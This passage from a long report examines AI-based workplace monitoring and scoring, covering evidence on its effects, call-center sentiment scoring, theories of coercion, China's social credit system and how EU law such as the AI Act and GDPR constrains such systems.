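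Experimental evidence suggests that workers can make good use of the data themselves. Li and Bernstein (2022), in *Effects of Transparent Performance Data on Employee Performance*, studied a service organization where only supervisors had been able to see the daily figures for each work group. When employees got access to the figures for everyone in their group, their strictly nonproductive time fell by 11% relative to employees without access. The gain in output was probably much smaller. If someone spends 30 minutes of an eight-hour shift unproductively, an 11% cut saves about three minutes, or 0.7% of the shift. Bernstein and Li (2025), in *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data*, appear to describe the same experiment, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

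### What separates good from bad monitoring

Ravid and colleagues sorted studies by the purpose that people had been given for the monitoring.

| Stated purpose | Task performance | Attitudes to work | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or administration | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Appraisal, preventing losses or profit | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
| No clear purpose | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.27 (not significant) | 0.19 |
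| Training and development | Too few studies | 0.20 (not significant) | No studies |

Monitoring without a clear purpose looks like the worst choice, since it raises stress without any sign of better work. But the margins of error overlap, and some estimates are based on only three studies, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

The last row matters most for current AI products because companies often describe them as coaching tools, as Burger King did with Patty. When Ravid's team did its analysis, researchers knew very little about how coaching by electronic monitoring affects stress or performance, so the better results for safety monitoring can't be used to defend coaching tools. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025) later surveyed 223 employees in China at two points in time for *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*. Developmental monitoring was associated with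 better performance, but so was monitoring meant to prevent misconduct, so it is doubtful that the purpose made the difference.

In studies that compared stricter with milder monitoring, people under the more invasive systems tended to have lower performance (−0.22) and a weaker sense of fairness (−0.16). Systems counted as more invasive if they covered more of what people did, recorded it in more personal detail or gave people less control. The performance result comes from six studies and could be anywhere from −0.42 to almost zero. It also seems to conflict with another result from the same team, in which tracking people's bodies or locations went with better task performance (0.19) and tracking the task itself made no difference (0.01). One possible reason is that many of the studies of body and location tracking were about safety, such as checking whether nurses clean their hands.

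Who sees the data also seems to matter. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), a summary from a German university, describes a study in which 886 people imagined working under various monitoring systems. They felt more anxious about being evaluated, and found the system less acceptable, when managers had access to the data. This may help explain a conflict in the evidence on feedback. Siegel and colleagues found signs that monitoring lowers satisfaction and raises stress more when it comes with performance targets and feedback, whereas Li and Bernstein's employees used feedback to waste less time. Those employees received the figures directly, and feedback that comes with a target and a manager's oversight can feel a lot like discipline. No experiment has yet given workers identical feedback and varied only whether their manager also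 sees it and can punish them for it.

The evidence on giving workers a say is mixed. Ravid and colleagues found that people who had more control over how and when they were monitored thought it fairer (0.26), and that people who knew more about the monitoring were more satisfied with their jobs (0.38). Siegel, König and Jörg expected similar benefits when they surveyed blue-collar workers in 29 German organizations for *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*. More monitoring went with more stress, as in other research, but they did not find that workers were protected by supervisors who consulted their staff, by influential works councils (elected bodies that represent employees) or by monitoring meant to help workers develop.

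Their survey averaged only about 13 workers per organization, so it could have missed moderate effects. The kind of influence also differed. Workers who can switch off a recording control it directly, while those with a works council rely on representatives who may or may not have persuaded management years ago. Workers have little reason to feel better about monitoring if consultation didn't change it.

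### A score for every call

AI has made it possible to judge everything a call center worker says. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 call center workers in the UK in November 2025. Of those in telecoms and finance, 81.3% had their voices constantly recorded. The recording typically comes with sentiment analysis, software that estimates how positive or negative a conversation is.

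Employers say that scoring every call is fairer than the old system, in which a supervisor judged workers on a few calls. They have a point, because a larger sample reduces the effect of luck. If a worker handles 80% of calls well, a score based on five calls will typically be off by about 18 percentage points through luck alone, while a score based on 400 will be off by about two. Employers also say that a complete record helps them spot recurring problems and training needs.

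But more calls, like repeated flags, only filter out random errors. If the software marks a worker down ten points for their accent, the score will still be ten points too low after 400 calls. Union representatives from eight call centers told Pannini and Benassi that they suspect the software of disadvantaging people with certain accents and neurodivergent people. Managers and developers typically reply that the software analyzes only the technical content of a call. Some workers' scores have dropped without explanation since the software arrived. Nobody has published error rates that would show whether the software is biased, and many of the managers don't seem to understand the scoring well.

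According to the union representatives, sentiment-related measures can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. If a worker earns £2,000 a month and £200 of it is variable, that is up to £80, or 4% of the total. This is still a substantial penalty for a tone of voice that the worker may not know how to change. People in Dong and colleagues' Minecraft experiment tolerated lower pay from a rule-based AI manager, but they didn't have to live on the money.

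Workers seemed less hostile to the software where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This evidence comes from interviews, and call centers that allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways. But the pattern fits Thiel's finding that fair treatment protects people's sense of responsibility.

Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that helps people with wills and probate, uses OpenAI's technology to check customer calls against more than 50 criteria and give managers pass-or-fail scores, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting. The system affects dozens of staff, one of whom described being monitored on "absolutely every word that you say".

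Co-op says that the AI supports managers and doesn't make decisions, and that reviewing every conversation helps the firm keep standards high and coach staff better. Both claims may be true, but checking each call against a long list of criteria can wrongly flag many good ones. If each of 50 checks wrongly fails a faultless call 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, 64% of faultless calls will fail at least one check. How much this hurts a worker depends on how the system combines the checks and how a manager reads the result. A manager who sees a failed item on most of someone's calls could easily conclude that the person is careless.

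The firm also uses the data to find ways to increase sales. Many callers have recently lost a relative, and the patience they need may not sell the most legal services. Workers who know that one recording serves both purposes have to guess which purpose their score will reflect.

### What workers report

Workers' own accounts are more useful than studies of average effects for understanding the worst cases. In October 2026, a coalition of research and labor organizations published *Bossware Comes to California*, which collects the experiences of 25 workers in fields such as healthcare, warehousing, software and cleaning. *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes the report's main findings, including that some employers use software that tries to detect workers' emotions and that some systems keep collecting data outside working hours. The report also describes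 workers who lost their jobs and couldn't find out whom to talk to about it.

The coalition campaigns for stricter rules, and the 25 accounts show that these things happen but not how common they are. Collecting data after a shift has ended is overreach in the sense used here, even if the data is accurate.

*As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports similar complaints. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist, treated patients with chronic conditions and often needed an interpreter to talk to them. Duong's employer timed the calls and appointments and asked in performance reviews why they took so long. Duong felt distrusted and close to hopeless, and eventually went on medical leave.

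An appointment through an interpreter takes longer because everything has to be said twice, so a pharmacist who accepts these patients will look slower than one who leaves them to colleagues. If the employer used the numbers to judge efficiency, it rewarded a form of free-riding.

Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organize, told the Associated Press that many employers are open about their monitoring tools and let employee boards review them, but that others rank and score people without telling them. Negrón also said the most intrusive tools are often tried first on workers with the least bargaining power. This makes it risky to judge the technology by the employers willing to discuss it.

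### An employer's rule and a group's norm

At work, unlike in the public goods game, an employer usually decides which contributions count and keeps much of what those contributions produce.

Suppose an employer takes three quarters of the pot in the group of four. If all four members contribute their 20 points, the pot grows to 128 points. The employer takes 96 and each member gets 8, which is less than the 20 each would have had if nobody had contributed. An enforcer that secured full compliance would therefore make every member worse off, even though the total is still 128 points.

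| Share of the pot that members keep | Each member's earnings if all contribute | Better than the 20 they would have kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | Yes |
| 75% | 24 | Yes |
| 62.5% | 20 | No difference |
| 50% | 16 | No |
| 25% | 8 | No |

Employers also pay wages. If the employer in the last row pays each member 14 points for contributing, each member ends up with 22 and the employer keeps 40, so everyone is better off than without the work. Contributing is then part of an exchange, and an employer who pays for 20 points of effort is entitled to check that workers provide it. But the wage was set for a certain amount of effort, so if better monitoring lets the employer demand more for the same 14 points, workers can end up worse off even as output and compliance rise.

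An employer's rule is a demand from one side of a bargain, backed by the power to withhold pay or work. A group's norm is something members expect of each other because they all gain when it is kept. Some conduct falls under both. For example, if four people in a call center share a queue of 80 calls an hour, each takes 20. If one of them secretly logs off, the other three have to take almost 27 each. The employer's rule against logging off therefore also protects the colleagues, and they might well want someone to enforce it. They have much less reason to care about a rule that requires each of them to sound cheerful.

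Some findings from the games apply in both cases. The arithmetic of errors does, because it doesn't depend on who set the rule or who profits from it. The warning against judging an enforcer by compliance applies even more strongly at work, because the employer sees the gain in output while the workers bear the stress.

The finding that sanctions raise contributions is less useful at work, where contributions are harder to measure. Duong's employer could count minutes but couldn't measure whether patients understood their medication. When a system measures only part of a job, people can improve that part by neglecting the rest, which may be one reason monitoring has so little effect on overall performance. Another may be that monitoring often comes without any penalty, so it isn't quite the same as a sanction. Many workers may also be doing most of what they can already, which would leave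 little for an enforcer to improve.

Findings that depend on members' goodwill toward each other carry over least to workplaces. Conditional cooperators contribute more when they see other group members contribute, but they may not respond the same way to a colleague working harder for the employer's benefit. At work they may respond more to how the employer treats them, as in Falk and Kosfeld's game. Communication, which let members agree on what they expected from each other, was the strongest predictor of efficient punishment in the 360-version experiment. But in Pannini and Benassi's study, employers often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, when little was left to agree on.

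Workers can sometimes pressure an employer into pausing monitoring, though few cashiers or call center workers have the leverage to do so. Tech Times UK reports that Meta began recording employees' keystrokes, mouse clicks and screens to train its AI models, and paused the project in June 2026 after more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against it.

A practical way to tell the two kinds of expectation apart is to look at what workers do when managers can't see them. Behind Bernstein's curtain, workers kept helping each other and kept the line moving, but dropped the parts of the official procedure that got in the way.

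## When does enforcement become coercion?

People are formally free to leave a strict employer or a bossy housing cooperative, but that freedom means little if they would lose their income or their home. It is then hard to tell whether they are following a norm or giving in to pressure. The philosophers Robert Nozick and Philip Pettit drew the line between the two differently, and many AI enforcers would count as coercive under one account but not the other.

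### Threats

Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion is about threats. According to *Coercion* (2026), a course handout that works through the essay, one person coerces another into not doing something when all of these conditions hold:

- The first person threatens to bring about some consequence if the other does it, and the other knows about the threat.
- The consequence makes the act much less attractive, which is part of the reason for threatening it.
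- The other person would end up worse off by acting and suffering the consequence.
- The other person holds back, at least partly to avoid it.

Offers change behavior too, so Nozick separates them from threats with a baseline, which is the normal or expected course of events. A threat would leave the target worse off than the baseline, and an offer would leave them better off. The baseline is often disputable. Suppose someone will save a drowning man only on certain terms. This is a threat if people normally rescue each other, but an offer if they normally let each other drown. Nozick also considers a slave owner who normally beats his slave but promises to stop if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer judged by what usually happens, but a threat judged by how people ought to treat each other. Nozick uses whichever of these baselines the target would prefer, so the slave faces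 a threat.

By this definition, most fines that work are coercive, including the 16-point fine that groups in Hangzhou voted for, but that doesn't make them wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long-standing view that states may coerce people because coercion makes private cooperation possible. A group can use Nozick's conditions to identify coercion, but not to decide when coercion is permissible.

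### Power that nobody has to use

Pettit (1996), in *Liberdade como antipoder*, the Portuguese translation of *Freedom as Antipower*, starts from the Roman contrast between a free person and a slave. A slave with a kind owner may never be threatened or beaten. Pettit still considers that slave unfree, because the owner could interfere at any time and nobody could stop it. He calls this domination. Only an outside check, such as a court or a union that can reverse a decision, protects against it, because the owner's good character can change.

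Critics object that Pettit's account makes nearly everyone unfree, because a person's neighbors could always gang up on them. The account therefore needs some threshold for how easily others could interfere and get away with it. The objection has less force for AI enforcers, because the operator may only need to change a setting, whereas neighbors would have to organize first.

The two accounts differ on scoring systems that people formally accepted but can't afford to leave. In a hypothetical case, a delivery company pays drivers $2,400 a month, and their next-best job would pay $1,600. The contract lets the company set the minimum score a driver needs to keep access to the app.

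| Situation | Threat, for Nozick? | Domination, for Pettit? |
|---|---|---|
| The company hires only drivers who accept the score | No, if the baseline is not having this job | Yes |
| The company adds the score after hiring | Yes, because the baseline was a job without it | Yes |
| The company could raise the cutoff but never mentions or does it | No | Yes |
| Drivers vote for a fixed penalty that an outsider can review | Yes | Mostly no |

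A driver who quits loses $800 a month, so the company can take up to that much in penalties or extra effort before the driver is better off leaving. On Nozick's account, that gap isn't coercion in itself, because the company didn't create the shortage of good jobs. For Pettit, the gap is a large part of the company's power over the driver, and the driver's consent to the terms doesn't reduce that power.

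Pettit's account seems the better guide to AI enforcers. Nozick's conditions for coercion require the target to know about the threat, so a secret score that gave some drivers worse shifts wouldn't coerce anyone. It would still leave those drivers at the company's mercy, and less able to protect themselves than if the company had threatened them openly. Nozick's baseline is still useful for judging how much a penalty takes from someone.

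### What holds human enforcers back

Groups have long been able to tolerate bossy members and petty foremen, partly because punishing people takes effort, the people punished can retaliate, and human enforcers see only a little of what others do.

In the group of four, a member has to give up 4 points to take 12 from a free-rider. Few people would do that over a breach that loses the group 1 point. If software can apply the penalty for a hundredth of a point, punishing that breach becomes worthwhile, and so does punishing minor behavior such as grumbling or arriving two minutes late.

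Retaliation wasted a lot of points in Melbourne, but the prospect of it also gives a bully reason to hesitate. When enforcers can't see everything, people can depart from a bad procedure, as the workers behind Bernstein's curtain did. Large-scale human enforcement also depends on helpers, who can refuse or comply half-heartedly.

An AI enforcer can remove all of these limits at once, and the technology does not replace them. Somebody has to write down a maximum penalty, a list of punishable conduct and a date when records expire. If the operator alone can change those rules, members still depend on the operator's goodwill, which Pettit does not count as a check.

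### Punishment can uphold bad norms

Rules about how to punish are not enough if the norm itself is harmful. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed why in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). In their mathematical model, some people follow a norm, punish anyone who breaks it, and punish anyone who fails to punish. Once nearly everyone does this, a person who breaks the norm loses more from being punished than they save by breaking it, and a person who obeys but refuses to punish others also loses out.

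This reasoning applies even when the norm doesn't benefit the group. If members each lose 12 points by doing something that helps nobody, a reliable 15-point penalty for refusing still makes it worth doing. The model shows that almost any norm could last once it has taken hold, but it doesn't show that harmful norms are as likely to take hold as useful ones.

*Peer Punishment Promotes Enforcement of Bad Social Norms* (2017), by Klaus Abbink, Lata Gangadharan, Toby Handfield and John Thrasher, found the same problem among real people. The researchers changed the public goods game so that every contribution made both the contributor and the group poorer. When members could punish each other, they contributed more, and the group earned less. In a second experiment, most participants judged it socially inappropriate not to contribute. People had apparently brought a usually sensible rule, "pay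 your share", into the game and enforced it even though it did only harm there.

Human groups can drift away from a harmful norm when members get tired of punishing people who break it. With an AI enforcer, which doesn't tire, the norm may last until someone decides to remove it.

### How a score can spread conformity

A score can enforce a norm even if the operator never fines anyone. *Digital Dystopia* (Tirole, 2020) uses a mathematical model to explain how. Tirole calls it an exercise in "(social) science fiction", so it is a warning about what could happen rather than evidence that it has.

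In the model, a good deed costs the giver c and is worth e to someone else. People differ in their generosity, v, which runs from 0 to 1, and a more generous person gets more satisfaction (v × e) from the deed. They also care about looking generous. They do the deed if

v × e − c + μ × Δ ≥ 0

Here μ is how much people care about their image, and Δ is how much more generous they appear if they do the deed than if they don't. If generosity is spread evenly, Δ is always 0.5. With e = 10, c = 9 and μ = 8, the half of the population with a v of at least 0.5 does the deed.

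A public score lets strangers judge a person's behavior, which gives that person more reason to behave well. This is useful when the deeds are valuable and people often deal with strangers. But for small favors among people who already know each other, the pressure can go too far. Tirole gives the example of people who feel obliged to wish a happy birthday to Facebook friends they hardly know.

A score usually covers only part of life, because outsiders can't reliably rate how someone treats a friend or spouse. Putting the same invented numbers into Tirole's equations gives these results when people care only about the opinion of those they already deal with:

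| Share of activities that the score covers | Do good deeds where rated | Do good deeds where unrated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 74% | 40% | 57% |
| 80% | 57% | 33% | 52% |
| All | 50% | – | 50% |

A good deed in a rated setting impresses everyone, so people concentrate their effort there. Once they have a good score, private kindness adds little to their image, so they do less of it. As the score covers more of life, a good record also takes more effort, so fewer people try for one. A narrow score therefore works best in this example. If people also cared what strangers thought, the fully rated population would behave better than the unrated one, but the score would still shift effort away from private life.

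The state, or any other operator, can then add political conformity to the score. Suppose it gives a good rating only to people who do good deeds and avoid criticizing the government. Citizens looking for a trustworthy tenant or business partner may not care about politics, but they still prefer someone with a good rating because it shows that the person does good deeds. A generous critic of the government gets the same bad rating as a selfish person, so the public ends up punishing dissent without meaning to.

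Requiring conformity for a good score reduces the good deeds that made the score worth reading. In another invented case, e, c and the weight on image among strangers are all 10. When the score covers good deeds alone, half of the population does them and nobody conforms. Suppose the government then requires conformity too, which would make 80% of people 1 point worse off each, while the other 20% would never conform. By Tirole's equations, 28% of the population conforms and does good deeds, and everyone else does neither. The government gains some obedience, but good deeds fall from 50% to 28%.

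The method works best among strangers, because people in a close-knit group already know how their neighbors behave and can ignore the state's rating. The state also has to keep out rival scores, since a private company would leave politics out and give people the information they want. And the public has to know how the state calculates the score. If officials gave bad ratings to people they disliked, nobody would use the ratings, because they would learn nothing from them about who is trustworthy. Publishing the formula is therefore not enough to protect people from a coercive score, and may even make the score more effective.

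In the harshest version of Tirole's model, people's ratings also fall if they associate with dissidents. People with good ratings then avoid those with bad ones, and the fear of losing friends becomes another reason to conform. But the penalty can backfire, because for some parameter values the model has two possible outcomes, one in which everyone conforms and one in which everyone dissents.

Private organizations can do this too. Tirole points out that Booking.com's default ranking reflects whether a hotel pays its fees on time, which matters much more to the company than to a traveler. The journal version, *Digital Dystopia* (Tirole, 2021), adds religious and professional organizations to the list. An employer could do the same by counting enthusiasm for management in a score meant to measure good work.

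### China's social credit system

China's social credit system is the usual example of a coercive score, but contrary to the popular image, it doesn't give each citizen one number that decides their fate. In 2014 the government published a plan for a national system by 2020. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from Stanford University, reports that 43 city governments were running pilots with different rules by 2018, and that no unified national framework had followed. Most local systems shared records between agencies, made little use of advanced algorithms and didn't watch people in real time. Clancy (2021), in *The Merits of Social Credit Rating in China?*, describes the system as a patchwork of public and private organizations whose information is mostly financial.

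These figures are several years old, but China continued to connect the parts of the system after the 2020 deadline. In March 2025, the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued 23 further measures to improve it.

A fragmented system can still be harsh. Local governments keep "redlists" of people to reward and blacklists of people to penalize. According to SCCEI, blacklisting can restrict a person's access to trains, hotels, good schools, government jobs and loans, and some cities shame people on billboards. Clancy cites a news report that a university suspended a student's application because of the father's record, a case similar to Tirole's guilt by association.

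Some local systems also combine political behavior with other conduct, as in Tirole's model. At least ten local governments have included penalties for petitioners or protesters. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* reports that local records often cover protesting and spreading unsanctioned information online. The lack of a single score probably weakens the effect, because a person with a bad record in one city or on one list may have a good one elsewhere.

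Nearly 80% of people in Chinese opinion surveys support social credit systems. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao tested whether this support is informed. They surveyed 750 students at three elite universities in 2019 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read that the system punishes people such as a drunk driver who causes an accident, another read that it punishes people who criticize the government, a third read both, and a control group read neither.

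Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about political punishment lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 points, while learning about the drunk driver didn't raise it. The drop was larger among students who got their news only from state media. The researchers also read 646 state media reports on the system. Only 2.8% were negative, and only one contained a sentence about possible political repression.

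Part of the support for the system depends on people not knowing what it can do. But 6.6 out of 10 is still fairly strong support, and elite students may not think like other citizens. Some respondents may also have hidden their doubts, since the system can punish criticism of the government.

Many supporters are worried about a real problem. Good Authority, a political science site, reports a survey in which 76% of respondents saw a general lack of trust in Chinese society as a problem. Xu and colleagues found more support among people with low social trust. In their national survey of 2,028 internet users, 62% said they would look differently at a friend with a low score or hesitate to think well of them. The social sanction therefore needs little help from the state, and Genevsky's random grades suggest it can work even when a score is meaningless.

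Clancy uses this lack of trust to argue for scoring. For most of China's history, people lived in villages or, later, work units where everyone knew each other, so gossip and family authority were enough to enforce norms. Since the late 1970s, hundreds of millions have moved to cities full of strangers, and the country hasn't had time to develop the institutions that create trust among strangers elsewhere. Clancy argues that citizens can't enforce norms themselves because of antisocial punishment. In one example, a mother in a Changsha mall attacked a boy who had stopped her daughter from cutting in line. He concludes that an authority people consider legitimate has to do the monitoring and punishing.

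The experiment Clancy cites, in which punishment lowered cooperation among Chinese participants, is weak support for the argument. In the 16-city study of antisocial punishment, students in Chengdu contributed almost as much as students in Melbourne when they could punish. Street fights also show little about how common the problem is.

Even if Clancy is right that China needs a central enforcer, that supports listing people who ignore court judgments, not penalizing petitioners. The argument for scoring is also strongest where courts are weak, because a score may substitute for courts in creating trust between strangers. But a score can't restrain whoever runs it, and citizens in those places have the least chance of getting a wrong or vindictive score overturned.

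### A test with six questions

Nozick's and Pettit's accounts and the problem of bad norms suggest six questions to ask about any enforcer. The table applies these questions to two invented cases. In the first, twelve households in a housing cooperative use software to keep score of shared chores. In the second, a call center scores every call and adjusts pay accordingly.

| Question | Chore score | Pay score |
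|---|---|---|
| Exit: what would leaving cost? | £300 a month in higher rent | £150 a month in lower pay |
| Scope: which conduct counts? | Chores on the shared list | Everything said on a call, including tone |
| Severity: how much can a member lose? | £10 per missed chore, at most £30 a month | Up to £80 a month |
| Duration: how long does a lapse count? | Three months | As long as the employer keeps the data |
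| Contestability: who can reverse a mistake? | The monthly residents' meeting | Nobody, since managers can't explain or change a score |
| Who chose the norm? | Residents, who vote on it every year | The employer |

The chore score is easier to defend, even though leaving the cooperative costs twice as much as leaving the job. The score covers only work that benefits all the residents, a bad month soon stops counting, and a resident who missed a chore because of illness can appeal to people who can cancel the penalty. Residents need these protections because leaving is so expensive.

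The residents' vote doesn't make every rule acceptable. Eleven households could vote to deduct points from the twelfth for having overnight guests. That rule would be overreach in scope, since guests don't affect whether the bins go out. Tirole's model applies to hostile majorities like this one as well as to governments. Using the score to decide who may renew their lease would be overreach in severity, because residents could then lose their homes, when before the most they could lose was £30 a month.

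The call center's score has problems on every row, but some of it is still legitimate. The employer pays for answered calls and accurate information, and colleagues who share the queue also want everyone to do their part. The main problems are scoring tone, keeping old mistakes on record and giving workers nobody who can correct an error. If the employer dropped tone from the score, deleted results after three months, agreed on the criteria with workers' representatives and let an independent person overturn scores, an £80 penalty would look much more like part of a fair agreement.

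The answers to these questions affect each other, so an enforcer shouldn't be judged by how many it passes. If members can leave easily, a group can reasonably enforce strange or strict norms. A meditation retreat may fine guests for talking, because anyone who finds that absurd can go home. When leaving is hard, the other five questions matter much more. However, a good appeal process can't justify a bad norm. If people are penalized for attending a protest, the penalty is wrong even when an appeal correctly establishes that they attended.

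## What does the law forbid or require?

An employer in the European Union is already breaking the law if it uses software to judge a call center worker's mood from their voice and pays them less because of it. Britain has no law specifically about AI, so a worker in the same situation there would have to rely on general data protection, employment and equality law. California has passed new rules on automated discipline, but they don't take effect until July 2027.

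| Law | What it controls | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Collecting and keeping personal data, and decisions made only by software | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Some social scoring, and inferring emotions at work | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI that evaluates workers or affects their pay, tasks or jobs | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
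| EU Platform Work Directive | Automated management of people who work through apps | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| California's SB 947 | Automated discipline and dismissal | Starts on 1 July 2027 |

### Social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans a scoring system when all of these conditions are met:

- Someone sells, introduces or uses an AI system.
- The system evaluates or classifies people or groups over a period of time, based on their social behavior or their personal characteristics.
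- The score leads to worse treatment that is either unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior, or happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

The last condition covers much of what this report calls overreach in setting and in severity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give examples of both. A welfare agency may not estimate the risk of benefit fraud from people's performance at work, because the two have no apparent connection. A city may not withdraw benefits from residents because they return library books late or don't volunteer enough, since the penalty is far too harsh for the behavior.

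The ban applies to companies as well as governments. Rewarding some people can break it if others end up worse off. Adding a human decision-maker doesn't make a system legal if the AI's output still plays an important enough part in the decision. If a regulator investigates, the developer and the user of the system have to show that the scoring is justified.

However, the ban does not cover most workplace scores. The Commission says employee evaluations are legal if they serve a specific purpose and follow other laws. It also allows insurers to charge drivers more for speeding, as long as the increase is proportionate. So a housing cooperative in the EU could probably use AI to score chores and charge small penalties for missed ones, but refusing to renew a lease over a few missed chores would be much riskier.

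### Inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. One reason given in the preamble is that the science is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Another is that workers and students have little power to object. The European Commission interprets "workplace" to include contractors, volunteers and job applicants.

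In one of its examples, a call center is forbidden to use voice recognition to track whether employees are angry, but may use it to track whether customers are. The call center may also use such software to train employees, but only if the results don't reach anyone responsible for HR and can't affect the employee's assessment or promotion, so calling a product a coaching tool doesn't by itself make it legal.

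An employer may still record behavior as long as it doesn't infer feelings from it. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile at the camera, but it may not use AI to infer that they are happy. Patty's count of "please" and "thank you" would probably be outside this ban too, if Burger King used it in Europe. Employers can't get around the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude".

The safety exception is narrow. An employer may check whether someone handling dangerous chemicals is too stressed to do so safely, but may not use the result to judge their work. Preventing theft doesn't count as a safety reason, and a system for detecting burnout remains illegal.

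The guidelines are most debatable on written text. The Commission limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes voices, faces and typing rhythm but not the meaning of written words. Software may therefore use what someone writes, but not how they type, to infer that they are irritated.

The European Commission interprets Article 5(1)(f) as covering only systems that use biometric data, although the article doesn't mention such data. The Commission takes this limit from the act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", a term the article doesn't use, and argues that the act's rules on emotion should have a similar scope. This is reasonable, but workers could argue that lawmakers would have used the defined term if they had wanted the limit. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as it acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited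 artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the act.

### Duties for high-risk systems

Most other AI scoring of workers is legal but "high-risk", so developers and employers have to meet extra requirements. According to *Recital 57*, part of the act's preamble reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, this is because such systems can seriously affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights.

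The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples that resemble the enforcers in earlier sections. In one, a law firm scores its lawyers partly on how quickly they answer emails and whether they volunteer for firm activities, then uses the score to assign clients. In another, a tutoring platform suspends tutors for a month if their score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks. A third system adjusts drivers' pay using passenger ratings and completion times. A human formally oversees that system, but appeals rarely change anything, and the Commission still treats it as high-risk.

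A system that gives employees private feedback on voluntary training is not high-risk. Neither is one that tracks parcels to find mislabeled packages, as long as it doesn't evaluate the workers who handled them. The act also exempts some systems that do only minor tasks, but not if they profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, so a system that scores individual workers will rarely qualify for this exemption. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) highlights this point in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

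The duties include managing risks, checking the quality of data, and giving trained people the authority to oversee the system. Employers have to tell workers and their representatives before using it. They also have to monitor how well it works and keep its logs for at least six months, as the Future of Life Institute's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* explains. Many employers will probably have these duties. *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees, though not all of those tools use AI.

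These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties for employment systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The delay doesn't affect the bans on social scoring and on inferring emotions at work.

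### When a score is already a decision

Until then, much of the protection against scores that the AI Act doesn't ban comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right has exceptions, for instance when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

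A 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice makes it harder for an employer to avoid Article 22 by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank used SCHUFA's score to decide whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise, people could be left without protection, because the scoring company could say that it had decided nothing and the bank might be unable to explain the score.

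The same reasoning could apply to a manager who has to discipline anyone below a certain score. If Corrin Kearney's account of the Domino's driving app is accurate, a similar arrangement in Europe might count as automated even though a colleague signs the warning. That would depend on how free the colleague was to disagree and how serious the consequences were. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* connects guidance on "meaningful human intervention" to both Article 22 and the ban on social scoring.

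### Amazon's scanners

Data protection law can limit monitoring even when no automated decision is involved. In December 2023, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million over its monitoring of workers, whose handheld scanners recorded what they did.

The CNIL called the system "excessively intrusive" (Reuters, *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*, 2024). Amazon said it strongly disagreed with the findings (SWF Institute, *Amazon Warehouse Data Collection Deemed "Intrusive"*, 2024), and it appealed.

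The dispute was mainly about three measurements, which PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* describes in detail:

| What the scanner flagged | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Storing an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | Legal, because it helps find mistakes and doesn't force anyone to work faster |
| More than ten minutes without a scan | Legal, because it ignores shorter pauses |
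| Inactivity just before or after a break | Legal, because it covers only a limited period |
| Keeping all quality and productivity measurements for 31 days | Illegal, because Amazon didn't show that it needed them for so long |

On 23 December 2025, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reduced the fine to €15 million. According to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the court found that the three measurements served Amazon's legitimate interests without intruding too far on workers' privacy or their health and safety. But it also found that Amazon had broken the GDPR's rule against holding more personal data than necessary, because it kept all the data for 31 days whatever the purpose.

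The regulator had similarly said that Amazon didn't need every detail from the past month to assess or train someone, according to *Employee monitoring*, a summary from the EDPB, the body that coordinates Europe's data protection regulators. The remaining fine also reflected failings that Amazon hadn't contested, such as not properly informing temporary workers.

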